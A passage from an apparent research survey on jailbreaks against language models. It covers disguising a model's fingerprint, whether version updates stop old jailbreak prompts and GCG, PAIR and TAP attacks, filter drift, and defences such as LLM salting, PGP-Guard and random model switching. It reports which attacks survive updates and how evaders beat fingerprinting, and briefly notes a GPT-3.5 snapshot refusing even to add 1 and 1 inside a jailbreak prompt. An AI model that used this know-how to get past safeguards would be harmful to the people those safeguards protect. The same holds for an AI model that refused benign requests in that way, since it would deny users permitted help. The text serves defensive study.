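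| Qwen2 1.5B as Qwen2 7B | 4 | 76 | 81 |
| Phi-3 mini as Phi-3 medium | 6 | 80 | 91 |
| Gemma 1.1 2B as Qwen2 7B | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Gemma 1.1 7B | 0 | 6 | 97 |

A model disguised as another member of its family was about as convincing as the real one, but disguising it as a model from a different family hardly worked at all against LLMmap. This seriously limits concealment, because a company would want an attacker to prepare for an unrelated model, not a larger version of the one it uses.

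Other tools gave different results. A classifier trained on ordinary chat replies, based on the method in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, accepted disguises between model families more than 95% of the time. Model Equality Testing, which statistically compares two models' text, accepted the disguise in 33% of tests for one pair and 7% for the other with only ten replies per test. With 1,000 replies, it detected every disguise, including those within a family.

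A disguise made for one tool may also fail against another. When Zhang and colleagues trained the cheap models to fool the other two tools but not LLMmap, the disguise worked against LLMmap at most 20% of the time. Versions trained against all three tools fooled LLMmap in 77 to 86% of tests but did less well against the other two. A company would therefore have to guess which tools an attacker might use and keep adding to the disguise as new tools appeared.

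Zhang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why the variety of questions matters. Let W be one of the strong model's tables of weights and W′ the corresponding table in the cheap model. LoRA adds a change AB of limited complexity, or rank, r. If x is the internal representation of a question, with d numbers, the smallest average error that training could achieve has an upper limit:

min E[|Wx − (W′ + AB)x|²] ≤ ‖W − W′‖² × (λ_(r+1) + … + λ_d)

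‖W − W′‖ measures the difference between the two tables, and the λs, in decreasing order, measure how much the questions vary in each direction. If the questions are all much alike, they vary in only a few directions, so the remaining λs and the error are close to zero. A small change is then enough to imitate the strong model on those questions.

A companion result shows that a LoRA change of low enough rank can't make the two tables of weights agree on every possible question. The proofs cover a single table, not a complete model, but they fit the experiments, in which LLMmap, which uses a narrow set of questions, was much easier to fool than a large statistical test.

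The training changed how the cheap model wrote but didn't make it more capable. On a set of school-level maths problems, the disguised Gemma model scored 8.7%, compared with 10.7% before training and 49.6% for the model it imitated. A user could have noticed that something was wrong by giving it a few hard problems.

### When each side knows the other's method

Developers of open-weight models sometimes want to recognise their model when someone else hosts it without permission. Many plan to do this with secret questions that only their model answers in a particular way. Nasery and colleagues tested ten such schemes by acting as a dishonest host who knows how a scheme works but not its secret questions. They evaded eight of the ten completely, and the other two 94% and 65% of the time. Evading a scheme usually reduced the model's performance on standard tests by less than 10%.

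Many of these schemes failed because they relied on an exact answer, and a host can alter the model's answers slightly without harming most replies. Others used strange-looking questions that a simple filter could catch. The developer also had to choose the questions before releasing the model, and the host could then study the model for as long as necessary.

Some fingerprints are much harder to evade. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents LLMPrint, which tests whether a product derives from a particular base model. It uses about 300 prompts, each optimised to make the base model slightly more likely to start its reply with one word than another. Fine-tuned derivatives tend to keep these biases. From output text alone, LLMPrint recognised 94.4% of further-trained derivatives of Llama 3 8B and did not mistake any unrelated model for a derivative.

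Hu and colleagues then tested evaders with different amounts of information. An evader who had the exact prompts and word pairs could train a derivative to reverse the preferences, and evaded detection completely. One who knew the method and its settings but had to guess the word pairs was much less successful. When the evader had only a general idea of the method, almost every derivative remained recognisable. The prompts therefore work like the secret key in Kerckhoffs's principle, and their owner can make new ones.

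Zhang and colleagues argue that a public audit has to disclose its methods so that others can check it, which lets a dishonest provider prepare for it. An attacker trying to identify a product's model has a similar task but doesn't have to convince anyone else, so they can keep their questions secret and change them after the product launches. The product's maker therefore has to choose in advance a disguise that will work against questions nobody has asked yet.

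This advantage depends on asking enough questions. When LLMPrint has access only to a model's text output, it samples each prompt 100 times, for a total of about 30,000 queries, and a product could easily limit queries on that scale. Thirty everyday questions would be much harder to stop. A disguise is therefore most promising for a product that rarely answers outsiders, such as an internal assistant, although an agent's actions and timings may still identify its model.

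Changing a model enough to escape recognition can also make it much less capable. Most of the derivatives that LLMPrint failed to identify had lost much of their general ability. The ones derived from one Mistral model scored about 20% lower than the original on standard tests. Their makers weren't trying to hide anything, so this doesn't prove that every effective disguise weakens a model this much, but a company could not count on heavy retraining to disguise its model without such a loss.

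### A new fingerprint with the old weaknesses

Even a perfect disguise would only make an attacker more likely to prepare for the wrong model, without making the underlying model more resistant to attack.

A fingerprint is a poor guide to how a model will respond to an attack. Pasquini and colleagues compared five Llama 3.1 derivatives. The one closest to the original no longer refused harmful requests, while the most altered one still refused them.

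Nobody has tested whether attacks made for the original cheap model still work on it after GhostPrint's training. They probably do, since GhostPrint uses LoRA, and Tan and colleagues found that their attack worked about as well on LoRA derivatives as on fully fine-tuned ones.

The imitation might even help an attacker who falls for it. In the distillation tests by Angell and colleagues, jailbreaks transferred better from the imitator to the model it had imitated. If transfer also improves in the other direction, attacks prepared for the model that LLMmap wrongly named would be more likely to work on the product than they were before it was disguised. The effect may be small within a model family, where this kind of training hardly changed the similarity between models, but an attacker could already use models from the same family as fairly good substitutes.

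Rewriting leaves the model's weaknesses in place too. If a jailbreak makes the first model write something harmful, a second model that preserves the meaning will pass on the harmful content in different words. The second model might refuse, but it would then be acting as a safety filter, which a company could use without hiding its model. A query-adaptive attack such as PAIR would also keep working, because its judge scores the content of replies and doesn't need to recognise the model's style.

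## Whether changing the model version stops old attacks

Hiding a product's base model doesn't remove the model's weaknesses, but switching to a newer version may remove some of them. The developer may have trained the new version to refuse prompts that were already circulating. The training may also have changed the weights enough to stop an input closely fitted to the old ones from working, even if the developer had never seen that input. But the new version may have weaknesses that the old one didn't.

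Changing the model version resembles hiding the model only when it breaks inputs closely fitted to the old version. Such an attack fails because the attacker prepared it for a different model, and the attacker can prepare it again for the new one. Training the new version against known prompts is an ordinary repair, which protects a product even if everyone knows which version it runs on. Most studies measure these effects together, but the kinds of attack that stop working give some idea of the cause.

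### Popular prompts and the snapshots of 2023

The best early evidence concerns GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt websites over a year. They sorted the prompts into families with similar wording and chose 55 from the 11 largest families and 129 from the smaller ones. They combined each chosen prompt with questions that OpenAI's rules forbade and sent them to three snapshots of GPT-3.5. The table gives success rates in per cent.

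| Snapshot | No jailbreak | 55 popular prompts, average | Best popular prompt | 129 other prompts, average | Best other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0 | 68.5 | 99.8 | 64.4 | 100 |
| June 2023 | 41.3 | 67.1 | 99.7 | 61.4 | 100 |
| November 2023 | 41.6 | 10.3 | 47.7 | 16.2 | 86.7 |

The June update made almost no difference. On the November snapshot, 39 of the 55 popular prompts (71%) succeeded less than 10% of the time. In March, 37 of them had succeeded more than 80% of the time. Three of the less common prompts still succeeded more than 80% of the time in November, compared with 50 in March.

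The November snapshot seems to have reacted to the jailbreak prompts themselves. It answered 41.6% of the forbidden questions when they were asked without a jailbreak, since many were fairly mild, such as requests for a legal opinion. It answered only 10.3% when the questions were placed inside a popular jailbreak prompt. It also refused to add 1 and 1 when the sum was placed inside one of the prompts that no longer worked. Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it.

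This looks much more like a fix than a fragile prompt breaking by accident. The fix was also narrow, because small changes to the wording raised the best popular prompt's success rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. Attackers typically found a better wording in fewer than ten attempts.

Takemoto (2024), in *All in How You Ask for It*, tested the same three snapshots with prompts from the same collection, but gave the attacker 24 prompts for each question and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. The success rate fell from 77.2% in March to 66.1% in June and 51.3% in November. The success rate therefore fell much less for an attacker with a list of old prompts than for the average prompt. Some of the remaining success didn't depend on the prompts, though. The November snapshot answered 34.4% of the questions at least once when Takemoto asked each one 25 times without any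 of the prompts.

Takemoto also tried a query-adaptive attack, which used the target snapshot to generate new rewordings of each question. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three snapshots, and needed about four attempts per success on the November one. When a different model, Gemini-Pro, did the rewording, success on GPT-3.5 fell from 81.0% to 65.1%, so the attack worked better when the current target reworded the questions.

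### Testing every two weeks

In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 12 attacks on OpenAI's default versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks from January to August 2024. On 16 February, OpenAI switched the default GPT-3.5 from the June 2023 snapshot to one from January 2024. Every attack except PAIR then became less successful. The switch stopped most of the copied prompts and most attacks that disguise a request through encoding or translation. The success rates of PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzz, which automatically varies existing jailbreak prompts, remained fairly stable.

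GPT-4's results hardly changed during those seven months, which is unsurprising because its default version stayed on the June 2023 snapshot throughout.

The researchers also ran their attacks on three generations of small Llama chat models, which makes it easier to compare reused prompts with rebuilt attacks. These are the success rates on 160 forbidden questions, in per cent:

| Attack | What the attacker does for a new version | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 |
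|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, a role-play script | Reuses the text | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer Mode v2, another script | Reuses the text | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Translation into Zulu | Reuses the method | 8 | 14 | 21 |
| GPTFuzz | Searches again, starting from old scripts | 41 | 31 | 25 |
| PAIR | Searches again | 48 | 46 | 41 |
| TAP | Searches again | 44 | 47 | 43 |
| GCG | Searches again, using the new weights | 56 | 51 | 48 |
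| No attack | Asks the question | 31 | 39 | 39 |

The two scripts completely stopped working, while PAIR, TAP and GCG lost at most eight percentage points over two generations. GPTFuzz, which starts from old scripts, declined more. Translation into Zulu became more successful, probably because the newer models understand Zulu better. Chu and colleagues give the same explanation for the success of such attacks on GPT-4.

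The totals make the rebuilt attacks look weaker than they were, because Llama 3.1 would answer many of the milder questions without an attack. It answered none of the questions about illegal activities when asked directly, but PAIR got it to answer half of them.

### Old attacks on the models of 2026

Current models still often resist published attacks. In *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), four older attacks failed against GPT-5.6 Sol on all 50 harmful requests tested. The paper's new attack had worked much better on the leading models of May 2026, but it still sometimes succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol after the researchers had reported it to developers.

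Part of the protection came from outside the model. In a test with other requests, filters on OpenAI's interface blocked the very long prompts that two of the older attacks use. A company that downloads an open-weight model, or rents one from a provider with weaker filters, may not have the same protection.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe replies to requests containing a jailbreak than to the same requests without one. Across all the systems tested, though, jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65%. The three exceptions resemble the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5, which refused almost anything inside a familiar jailbreak prompt. They may have learned to treat such prompts as a warning sign, but some attacks may also have confused them.

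Other techniques work on several current models. Timm and colleagues identified three broad techniques that consistently raised attack success rates across different kinds of harm on the models for which they had found universal templates. A product that switched from one of these models to another would probably still be vulnerable to them.

### Inputs that fit the old weights

These tests don't show how often an update breaks a suffix optimised on the previous version. Chu and colleagues ran GCG from scratch on each Llama model, and outsiders can't run it on GPT-3.5.

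In fine-tuning experiments by Tan and colleagues, many suffixes stopped working but a fair share survived. A minor update might have a roughly similar effect if it changes the weights about as much as those short training runs did. An attacker who has several suffixes would then probably still have one that works.

A new generation trained from scratch is more like a different model. Chu and colleagues also made attacks on Vicuna and sent them unchanged to eight other models. GCG suffixes succeeded 35% of the time on average, below the 40% for questions without an attack. Readable prompts from AutoDAN succeeded 55% of the time. The researchers suggest that attacks often transfer through their meaning rather than their exact tokens.

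A large update should therefore protect a product well against gibberish suffixes made for the previous version, but much less against readable prompts, unless the developer has trained the new version to refuse them.

### Newer versions that resist less

An update can also make a model easier to attack. Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Over Time*, ran GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP on successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen models. They concluded that later versions were not consistently more robust. That conclusion also covers two other tasks, and the results for jailbreaks alone are mixed:

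- For GPT-3.5, the November 2023 snapshot resisted jailbreaks best, and the January 2024 snapshot that replaced it was weaker.
- For GPT-4, the January 2024 snapshot resisted all three attacks best. The April 2024 snapshot was the weakest of the four against GPTFuzz.
- For GPT-4o, the newest version resisted the attacks better than the earlier ones.
- For Qwen, the newest 7-billion-parameter model resisted attacks better than its predecessors, but the newest 32-billion-parameter model resisted them less well. At 72 billion parameters, upgrading didn't make the model safer against these attacks.

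In the other two tasks, models had to classify text despite misleading changes and choose the true answer over an invented one. The GPT-3.5 snapshot that resisted jailbreaks best did worst at classification. Even with unaltered text, it correctly judged whether a passage was positive or negative only 18.9% of the time, compared with 87.4% and 74.2% for the other two snapshots, partly because it often ignored the required answer format.

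Liu and colleagues suspect that safety measures caused this trade-off. To test this, they trained a Qwen2 model on about 20,000 safety examples. It then refused more jailbreaks but did worse on three of five classification datasets. Newer models can therefore be better at resisting jailbreaks even when they are no more robust overall.

One of the measures in the study can also be misleading. If R is the share of forbidden questions that a model refuses without a jailbreak, and R′ is the share it refuses under attack, the performance drop is

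(R − R′) / R

Suppose an old version refuses 50% of plain questions and 40% under attack, and a new one refuses 95% and 60%. The relative drop in refusals rises from 20% to 37%, although the new version refuses more in both cases. Something similar happened with the small Qwen models, so the refusal rate under attack is a better guide for a product's maker than the drop.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *JailMeter*. They reran 11 published attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models, and the attacks generally succeeded less often on the newer models in each family. They counted a jailbreak as successful only if the reply fully answered the original question, which excludes many vague or irrelevant replies that other judges accept.

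Human-written prompts don't always become less effective on newer models either. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) sent the same 726 prompts, written by professional testers, to two generations of models that accept both text and images. Half of the prompts included an image, and people rated the replies for harm. The success rate rose from 19% on GPT-4o to 27% on GPT-5, and from 9% on Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 19% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It fell from 62% to 55% between two Pixtral models and from 39% to 34% between two Qwen models.

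The newer GPT and Claude models refused outright less often, which may explain much of the increase in attack success. For GPT, the increase came from prompts with images, where success rose from 9 to 27%. With text alone, it fell slightly, from 30 to 26%. These figures come from the study's appendix, but the main text gives much lower rates for GPT-4o, at 4% for text and 7% for prompts with images, which would make GPT-5 weaker with text as well. The two rounds also used different numbers of raters, so small differences between generations may not mean much.

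In Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a study of three Claude models, Fable 5 resisted attacks better than Opus 4.8, but the newer Fable 5.1 resisted them least of the three. A change of attacking model may explain part of that result.

Fable 5 resisted TAP better than Opus 4.8 mostly because it more often gave no reply. It replied to 56.1% of attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, TAP succeeded at nearly the same rate on both models, 9.7% and 10.1%.

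The models also failed on different subjects. Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable to technical requests, such as those about ransomware, which almost never succeeded on either Fable model. On Fable 5.1, a single persuasive message succeeded for 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation. An update that stops an attacker's old requests from working may therefore allow others to succeed.

Studies that compare only two versions can miss such reversals. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found this problem in a related field, the security of code written by language models. In three model families, the gap between how often the code worked and how often it was also secure was smaller in the newest version than in the first, but it had widened in between. A product that used one of the middle versions would have been worse off than the long-term trend suggested.

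### Products that keep the old weights

A derivative doesn't benefit automatically when the developer of its base model fixes a weakness. Let W₁ be the weights of the original base model and D the change made by the product maker's fine-tuning. The product runs on

W₁ + D

If the base model's developer releases improved weights W₂, the product still runs on W₁ + D. To get the improvement, the product's maker has to fine-tune W₂ and test the result, which may be expensive if the original training was extensive.

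A new version of a product may use the same base model as the old one. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, the same base it used for Composer 2. Moonshot has since released Kimi K2.6, but Cursor's customers would get any improvements in it only through a new Cursor model. Further training on the old base may not be enough to stop old attacks, since Tan and colleagues found that many of a base model's weaknesses survive fine-tuning.

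Old attacks remain available. Five of the prompts that Shen and colleagues collected succeeded at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days. If the base model's developer blocks such a prompt in a new version, attackers can still use it on models derived from the earlier version. An attacker who has the open weights of both versions can also search for attacks that work only on the old one.

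Products that rent a model can also end up running an old version. GPT-4's default version stayed on the June 2023 snapshot until at least August 2024, although OpenAI had released several newer ones. Liu and colleagues found that this snapshot was the weakest of the four they tested against PAIR and TAP. It refused only 53.7% of forbidden questions without a jailbreak. Customers who hadn't chosen a version therefore got one of the easiest to attack. The default GPT-3.5 went straight from the June 2023 snapshot to the January 2024 one, skipping the snapshot that resisted jailbreaks best.

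The maker of a derivative can add its own safety training without waiting for a new base model. This helped Liu and colleagues' Qwen2 model, though it made the model somewhat worse at other tasks. Safety training also weakened PGP in Tan and colleagues' experiments, but most of the attacks still worked.

### Filters become outdated as well

A company can update a filter more often than its language model, but a filter that never changes gradually becomes less effective. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) arranged 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless messages by date, from February to December 2023. Their detector, trained on the first month's data, missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

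They then retrained the detector every week on the new messages, using its own labels instead of human ones. When the detector was set to block one harmless message in 1,000, retraining lowered the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%. The method worked because popular jailbreaks changed slowly, so the detector could usually recognise each week's jailbreaks from its training the week before.

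The detector could fail against a completely new kind of attack, because it would label the attack harmless and then train on that wrong label. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second check, which extracts the suspected jailbreak from a message, combines it with questions already known to be harmful and tests whether a model answers them. This check was better at finding unfamiliar attacks such as GCG suffixes. Overall, it missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged one harmless message in 100, a false-alarm rate too high for automatic blocking on a busy service.

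The researchers say that the safety training in deployed models is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks, because retraining a large model is slow and expensive. A filter is therefore probably the quickest way for the maker of a derivative to respond to a new attack. The results are limited, however, because the data contains only single messages written by people and the study assumes that attackers don't adapt to the detector.

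### What rotating versions achieves

Moving to a newer version can greatly reduce the success of copied prompts, but switching back and forth between versions doesn't add to that protection, because returning to an older version restores the weaknesses that the newer one had fixed. If a product had chosen at random between the June and November 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 for each conversation, the average popular prompt would have succeeded (67.1 + 10.3) / 2 = 38.7% of the time, compared with 10.3% if the product had stayed on the November snapshot.

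Even after a good update, an attacker who tries many old prompts has a reasonable chance of finding one that still works. Of the 129 less common prompts that Shen and colleagues tested, three still succeeded more than 80% of the time in November. An attacker who picked one of the 129 at random would have had a 2% chance of choosing one of those three, but trying 30 different ones would have raised that chance to 55%.

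Rotation does even less against someone who rebuilds the attack after each change. If a product changes version every T days and rebuilding takes t days, the attacker has a working attack for this share of the time:

(T − t) / T

In Chu and colleagues' tests, GCG took about 16 minutes per question on Llama 2, and PAIR took about two and a half minutes on GPT-3.5. If a company changed versions every 30 days, an attacker who started at once and succeeded in 16 minutes would be without a working attack for 0.04% of the time. Daily changes would raise that to about 1%, but few companies could properly test a new version every day.

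GCG needs the new version's weights, so this calculation applies to GCG only if the product switches between open-weight models and the attacker knows or can guess which one it now uses. Hiding the current version could therefore add some protection, but there are usually few candidates, and an attacker can look for a prompt that works on all of them. An attacker would find it harder to prepare for a private change to the product's weights, because they couldn't obtain a copy of the changed model.

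Rotating model versions is most useful for a product whose replies the attacker can't see, such as an internal email assistant, because the attacker may not notice that an update has broken the attack. For a public chatbot, a company would do better to test each version against current attacks rebuilt for that version, choose the one that performs best, and keep it until a newer one does better in the same tests.

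## Giving each deployment its own secret variation

A company can also disclose its base model but change its own copy in a way outsiders can't reproduce, to make attacks prepared on the public model fail on the product. This fits Kerckhoffs's principle better than hiding the model's name does, because attackers may know the method and the base model as long as they don't know the particular change. That change serves as a key, which the company can replace after a leak.

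### Salts and precomputed tables

The idea comes from password storage. A website usually stores a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but hard to reverse. An attacker who steals the hashes can compare them with a table of hashes for common passwords. Computing the table takes a long time, but it then works on every site that uses the same hash function. To prevent this, a site adds a different random string, called a salt, to each password before hashing it. Two users with the same password then have different hashes, and the attacker has to repeat the work for every salt.

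In *Locking it down*, Vörös, who works for the security company Sophos, applies this idea to language models and calls it LLM salting. Many companies deploy the same few models with little customisation, so an attacker can prepare a jailbreak once, like a precomputed table, and use it on all of them.

The analogy with password salting is imperfect. Even a tiny change to a password changes its whole hash, so a table of precomputed hashes is useless against salted passwords. A slightly changed language model still behaves much like the original, so some old attacks may keep working. There are also so many possible random salts that two users hardly ever share one, but nobody knows how many usefully different variations of a model exist.

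Secrecy also matters more for models than for password salts. Sites often store salts next to the hashes, because a salt only has to make the attacker start again. With a model's weights, an attacker can start again quickly, since a GCG search can take only minutes, so a salted model needs private weights.

### Moving the refusal direction

LLM salting changes how a model represents refusal internally. It builds on Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, who traced refusals largely to one direction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. To find this refusal direction, Vörös averaged the activations for harmful prompts and for harmless ones and took the difference:

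r = mean(h for harmful prompts) − mean(h for harmless prompts)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer and token position. The calculation gives a candidate direction for each layer and position, and a further test picks the one that controls refusals best.

Vörös then fine-tuned the model with an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. In outline, the loss is

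ordinary training loss + penalty for alignment between h and r on harmful prompts

The first term rewards the model for giving the right reply, including a refusal where appropriate. The second pushes its activations away from the old refusal direction in layers 16 to 20, where the refusal signal had been strongest. The model therefore has to keep refusing while representing refusals differently. Ordinary fine-tuning left the activations closely aligned with the old direction, which may help explain why so many weaknesses remain after it.

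The test used 300 GCG prompts for each of two open models from 2023, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B. All the prompts worked on the original models. After salting, 2.75% worked on LLaMA-2 and 1.35% on Vicuna. On LLaMA-2, fine-tuning on the same data without the extra term left about 40 to 60% of the attacks working, and so did changing the system prompt. The fine-tuning result is close to the share of GCG successes that survived fine-tuning in Tan and colleagues' experiments, so that baseline looks realistic.

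The training data and the test both drew harmful requests from AdvBench, and Vörös doesn't say whether the two sets overlapped. Overlap alone wouldn't explain the result, though, because the ordinary fine-tuned model had the same training data.

The salted models also scored about the same as before on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but this is weak evidence that they still work well as chatbots. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) found in *AnchorRep* that circuit breakers made 77% of a Llama 3 model's replies to harmless requests unreadable, while its MMLU score fell by only 1.6 points. A model can also refuse many harmless requests without scoring lower on such a test.

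Salting probably works because GCG suffixes depend on the old refusal direction. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that jailbreak prompts reduce a model's activity along that direction. A suffix optimised to do this on the public model may have little effect once salting has moved the direction. Vörös suggests that salting effectively reverses it, so the old suffixes push the model towards refusing. This explanation is tentative because the evidence is a set of graphs, and the article's text contradicts one of its captions about which way GCG moves the activations.

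If salting reverses the direction, it may involve little that is secret. Anyone can calculate r from the public model, and the extra term only pushes the activations away from r, without choosing a random new direction for each company. Two companies that salted the same model could therefore end up with similar copies. An attacker could then salt their own copy, optimise a suffix on it and use that suffix against both companies' models.

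Sophos, in *Getting salty with LLMs* (2025), claimed that salting forces attackers to recompute their attacks for each salted copy. The published experiment doesn't show this, because it only covered attacks developed on the unsalted model. Testing the claim would require salting the same model several times and trying attacks developed on one copy against the others. A company could also turn the activations towards a randomly chosen direction and keep that direction secret as a real key. Vörös didn't test this either.

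### Rearranging the weights before fine-tuning

PGP-Guard, the defence that Tan and colleagues propose in *One Leak Away*, has an explicit key. Before fine-tuning, the product's maker uses a random secret key k to transform the base model's weights θ into new weights η_k(θ). The new weights must give the same output for every input x:

f(x; η_k(θ)) = f(x; θ)

The transformation has two parts. The first reorders the units in each multilayer perceptron (MLP), a part of the model that multiplies its input X by one table of weights, applies a simple function σ and multiplies the result by a second table:

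MLP(X) = W₂σ(W₁X + b₁) + b₂

If P is a reordering, the new weights are PW₁, Pb₁ and W₂Pᵀ. The Pᵀ undoes the reordering, so the output stays the same.

The second part rescales the attention heads, which determine how much each token influences the others. A head compares two sets of numbers, Q and K. PGP-Guard multiplies Q by random factors and divides K by the same factors, which leaves their product unchanged. It does the same to another pair of tables in each head.

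Tan and colleagues found that the defence worked much better against their own attack, PGP, than the other defences they tried did. On derivatives of four base models, it cut the average transfer success rate from 67.2–89.0% to 18.2–31.2%. Across all eight base models, the average with the defence was 26.1%, less than half the rate with circuit breakers.

The guard had little effect on ordinary performance. On maths problems, a guarded Llama 2 derivative scored 29.3%, compared with 28.3% for an unguarded one. On two programming tasks, the share of replies with valid code fell from 83.1% to 80.0% and from 100% to 96.1%.

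The researchers also simulated an attacker who knows the method and guesses the key. The attacker applies a random key to the public base model, fine-tunes the result and uses it to prepare an attack. Each guess took about 12 hours of GPU time. The table gives the average percentage of attacks that succeeded across five derivatives. The last column uses the best of ten guesses for each derivative.

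| Base model | No defence | PGP-Guard | PGP-Guard, best of ten guessed keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69.6 | 18.2 | 23.3 |
| Deepseek 7B | 89.0 | 31.2 | 35.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 71.0 | 26.6 | 30.8 |

Ten guesses therefore gained the attacker only four or five percentage points. This test meets Kerckhoffs's standard better than the salting test did, because the attacker knows everything except the key.

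### Why rearranging the weights might help

PGP-Guard's effectiveness is surprising because, immediately after the transformation, the model gives exactly the same replies as the public base model. Every jailbreak for one therefore works on the other, so any protection has to arise during the fine-tuning that follows.

When fine-tuning begins, the transformed model differs from the original only in numbers inside its MLP and attention blocks. Each block still produces the same output, so the hidden states that pass from layer to layer don't change. PGP uses those hidden states to steer its search. Tan and colleagues nevertheless argue that the transformation gives the model a different internal representation.

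Reordering the MLP units can't contribute to the protection, because fine-tuning treats every unit by the same rules. Let L(θ) be the training loss and s the size of a training step. The gradient, ∇L(θ), gives the direction in which the loss increases fastest. Reordering the weights doesn't change the loss, so it simply reorders the gradient. One step from the reordered weights gives

Pθ − s × P∇L(θ) = P(θ − s × ∇L(θ))

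A training step on the reordered model produces the same weights as a step on the original, in a different order. The same holds for every later step, and for common optimisers such as Adam. After fine-tuning, the reordered model would therefore behave exactly like a model fine-tuned from the original, apart from rounding errors and the randomness that makes any two training runs differ slightly.

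Each MLP in Llama 2 7B has 11,008 units, which can be arranged in an enormous number of orders. All of these orders produce the same behaviour, so keeping the order secret adds nothing to the key an attacker has to guess.

Rescaling is different because it changes how far each training step moves the model. Take a model whose output depends only on the product of two weights, a and b, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to that product. A small training step changes the product by about

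−s × g × (a² + b²)

If the maker first multiplies a by c and divides b by c, the product is still ab, but the same step now changes it by about

−s × g × (c²a² + b²/c²)

With a = b = 1 and c = 3, the product moves about 4.6 times as far. Adam reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Random factors throughout the attention heads therefore make some parts of the model learn faster and others more slowly, so fine-tuning can produce a different model.

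Rescaling could thus explain the protection, but nothing shows that it does. Tan and colleagues found that changing the overall learning rate made no systematic difference to PGP, though random factors in thousands of places might have a stronger effect. They report results only for reordering and rescaling combined. Testing each separately would show whether the reordering has no effect.

Attacking the transformed model before any fine-tuning would also help, because PGP should then work as well as it does on the public model. If it didn't, the transformation would have changed the model by accident. This mistake is easy to make because Llama models encode word order by rotating pairs of numbers in Q and K, and the rescaling is exact only if it multiplies both numbers in a pair by the same factor.

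The size of the effect is also puzzling. PGP prompts from the right base model averaged only 26% on guarded derivatives, while prompts from even the least effective wrong base model got about 37% on ordinary ones. PGP-Guard therefore seems to do more than make a derivative unfamiliar to the attacker. It may make the model harder to attack in general, or it may only interfere with prompts from that base model. If it only interferes with those prompts, an attacker might do better by deliberately starting from the wrong model, but the researchers don't report testing this.

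*Disrupting Model Merging* (2025) introduced the transformation to stop people from combining a company's published model with another by adding or averaging their weights. It works there because averaging two sets of weights in different orders produces nonsense. A jailbreak attacker never combines the weights, so that reason doesn't apply to jailbreaks.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who obtained the protected weights could approximate the key, and *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026) examines the weaknesses of such transformations. These risks matter less for a product that keeps its weights private, but anyone who stole the weights could attack the model directly without recovering the key.

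### Switching at random

A product can also vary from one request to the next, which security researchers call a moving-target defence. Chen, Paliwal and Yan (2023), in *Jailbreaker in Jail*, built a system that chooses randomly among replies from eight chatbots and filters out any that are unsafe or unhelpful. It lowered attack success from 37.5% to 0% and refusals from 50% to 0%. These figures reflect both the random choice and the filter, and a good filter might have achieved much the same with one chatbot.

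Running eight models is expensive, so *FlexLLM* (Chen, Guo and Yan, 2024) varies the settings of a single model. For each request, it randomly picks the sampling settings and one of several safe system prompts. A company that rents its model and can't change the weights can also use this method. The researchers tested it on five small open models against ready-made prompts from four attacks, including GCG and PAIR. In the best case, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 0%, and the method beat the six other defences tested on three of the five models.

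It is hard to tell why this worked. The researchers first try thousands of combinations of settings on harmful requests, then use the results to weight the random choice. As they describe it, combinations that led to refusals become less likely to be chosen, which is the opposite of what a defence should do. The attacker in their tests also never saw the product's replies.

An attacker who can repeat a prompt may even benefit from random switching. Suppose a product picks one of m models at random for each message, and the attacker's prompt works only on the weakest. The chance of reaching that model at least once in n attempts is

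1 − (1 − 1/m)ⁿ

If a product randomly picks one of eight models for each attempt, and only one is vulnerable to a given prompt, an attacker who tries the prompt eight times has about a 66% chance of reaching the vulnerable model. A product that always used one of the seven stronger models would have resisted the prompt every time. Random sampling settings have a similar problem, since each repetition is another chance to get a weak combination. Giving each user a fixed model or setting would prevent this, but an attacker could open several accounts.

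Some products choose a model based on the request's content, so an attacker can try to influence the choice. The best measurements of this come from Gmail, which uses a small neural network called Magika to identify the type of an attached file and send it to a scanner for that type. Magika isn't a language model, but Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, attacked it with an adapted version of GCG. Changing 13 bytes of a file made Magika misidentify it 90% of the time, and the file still worked. The researchers also got a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own test account after removing its file extension.

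A chatbot that sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to a stronger model might have the same weakness. An attacker could word a harmful request so that it goes to whichever model is easier to jailbreak.

### Attackers who train their own copies

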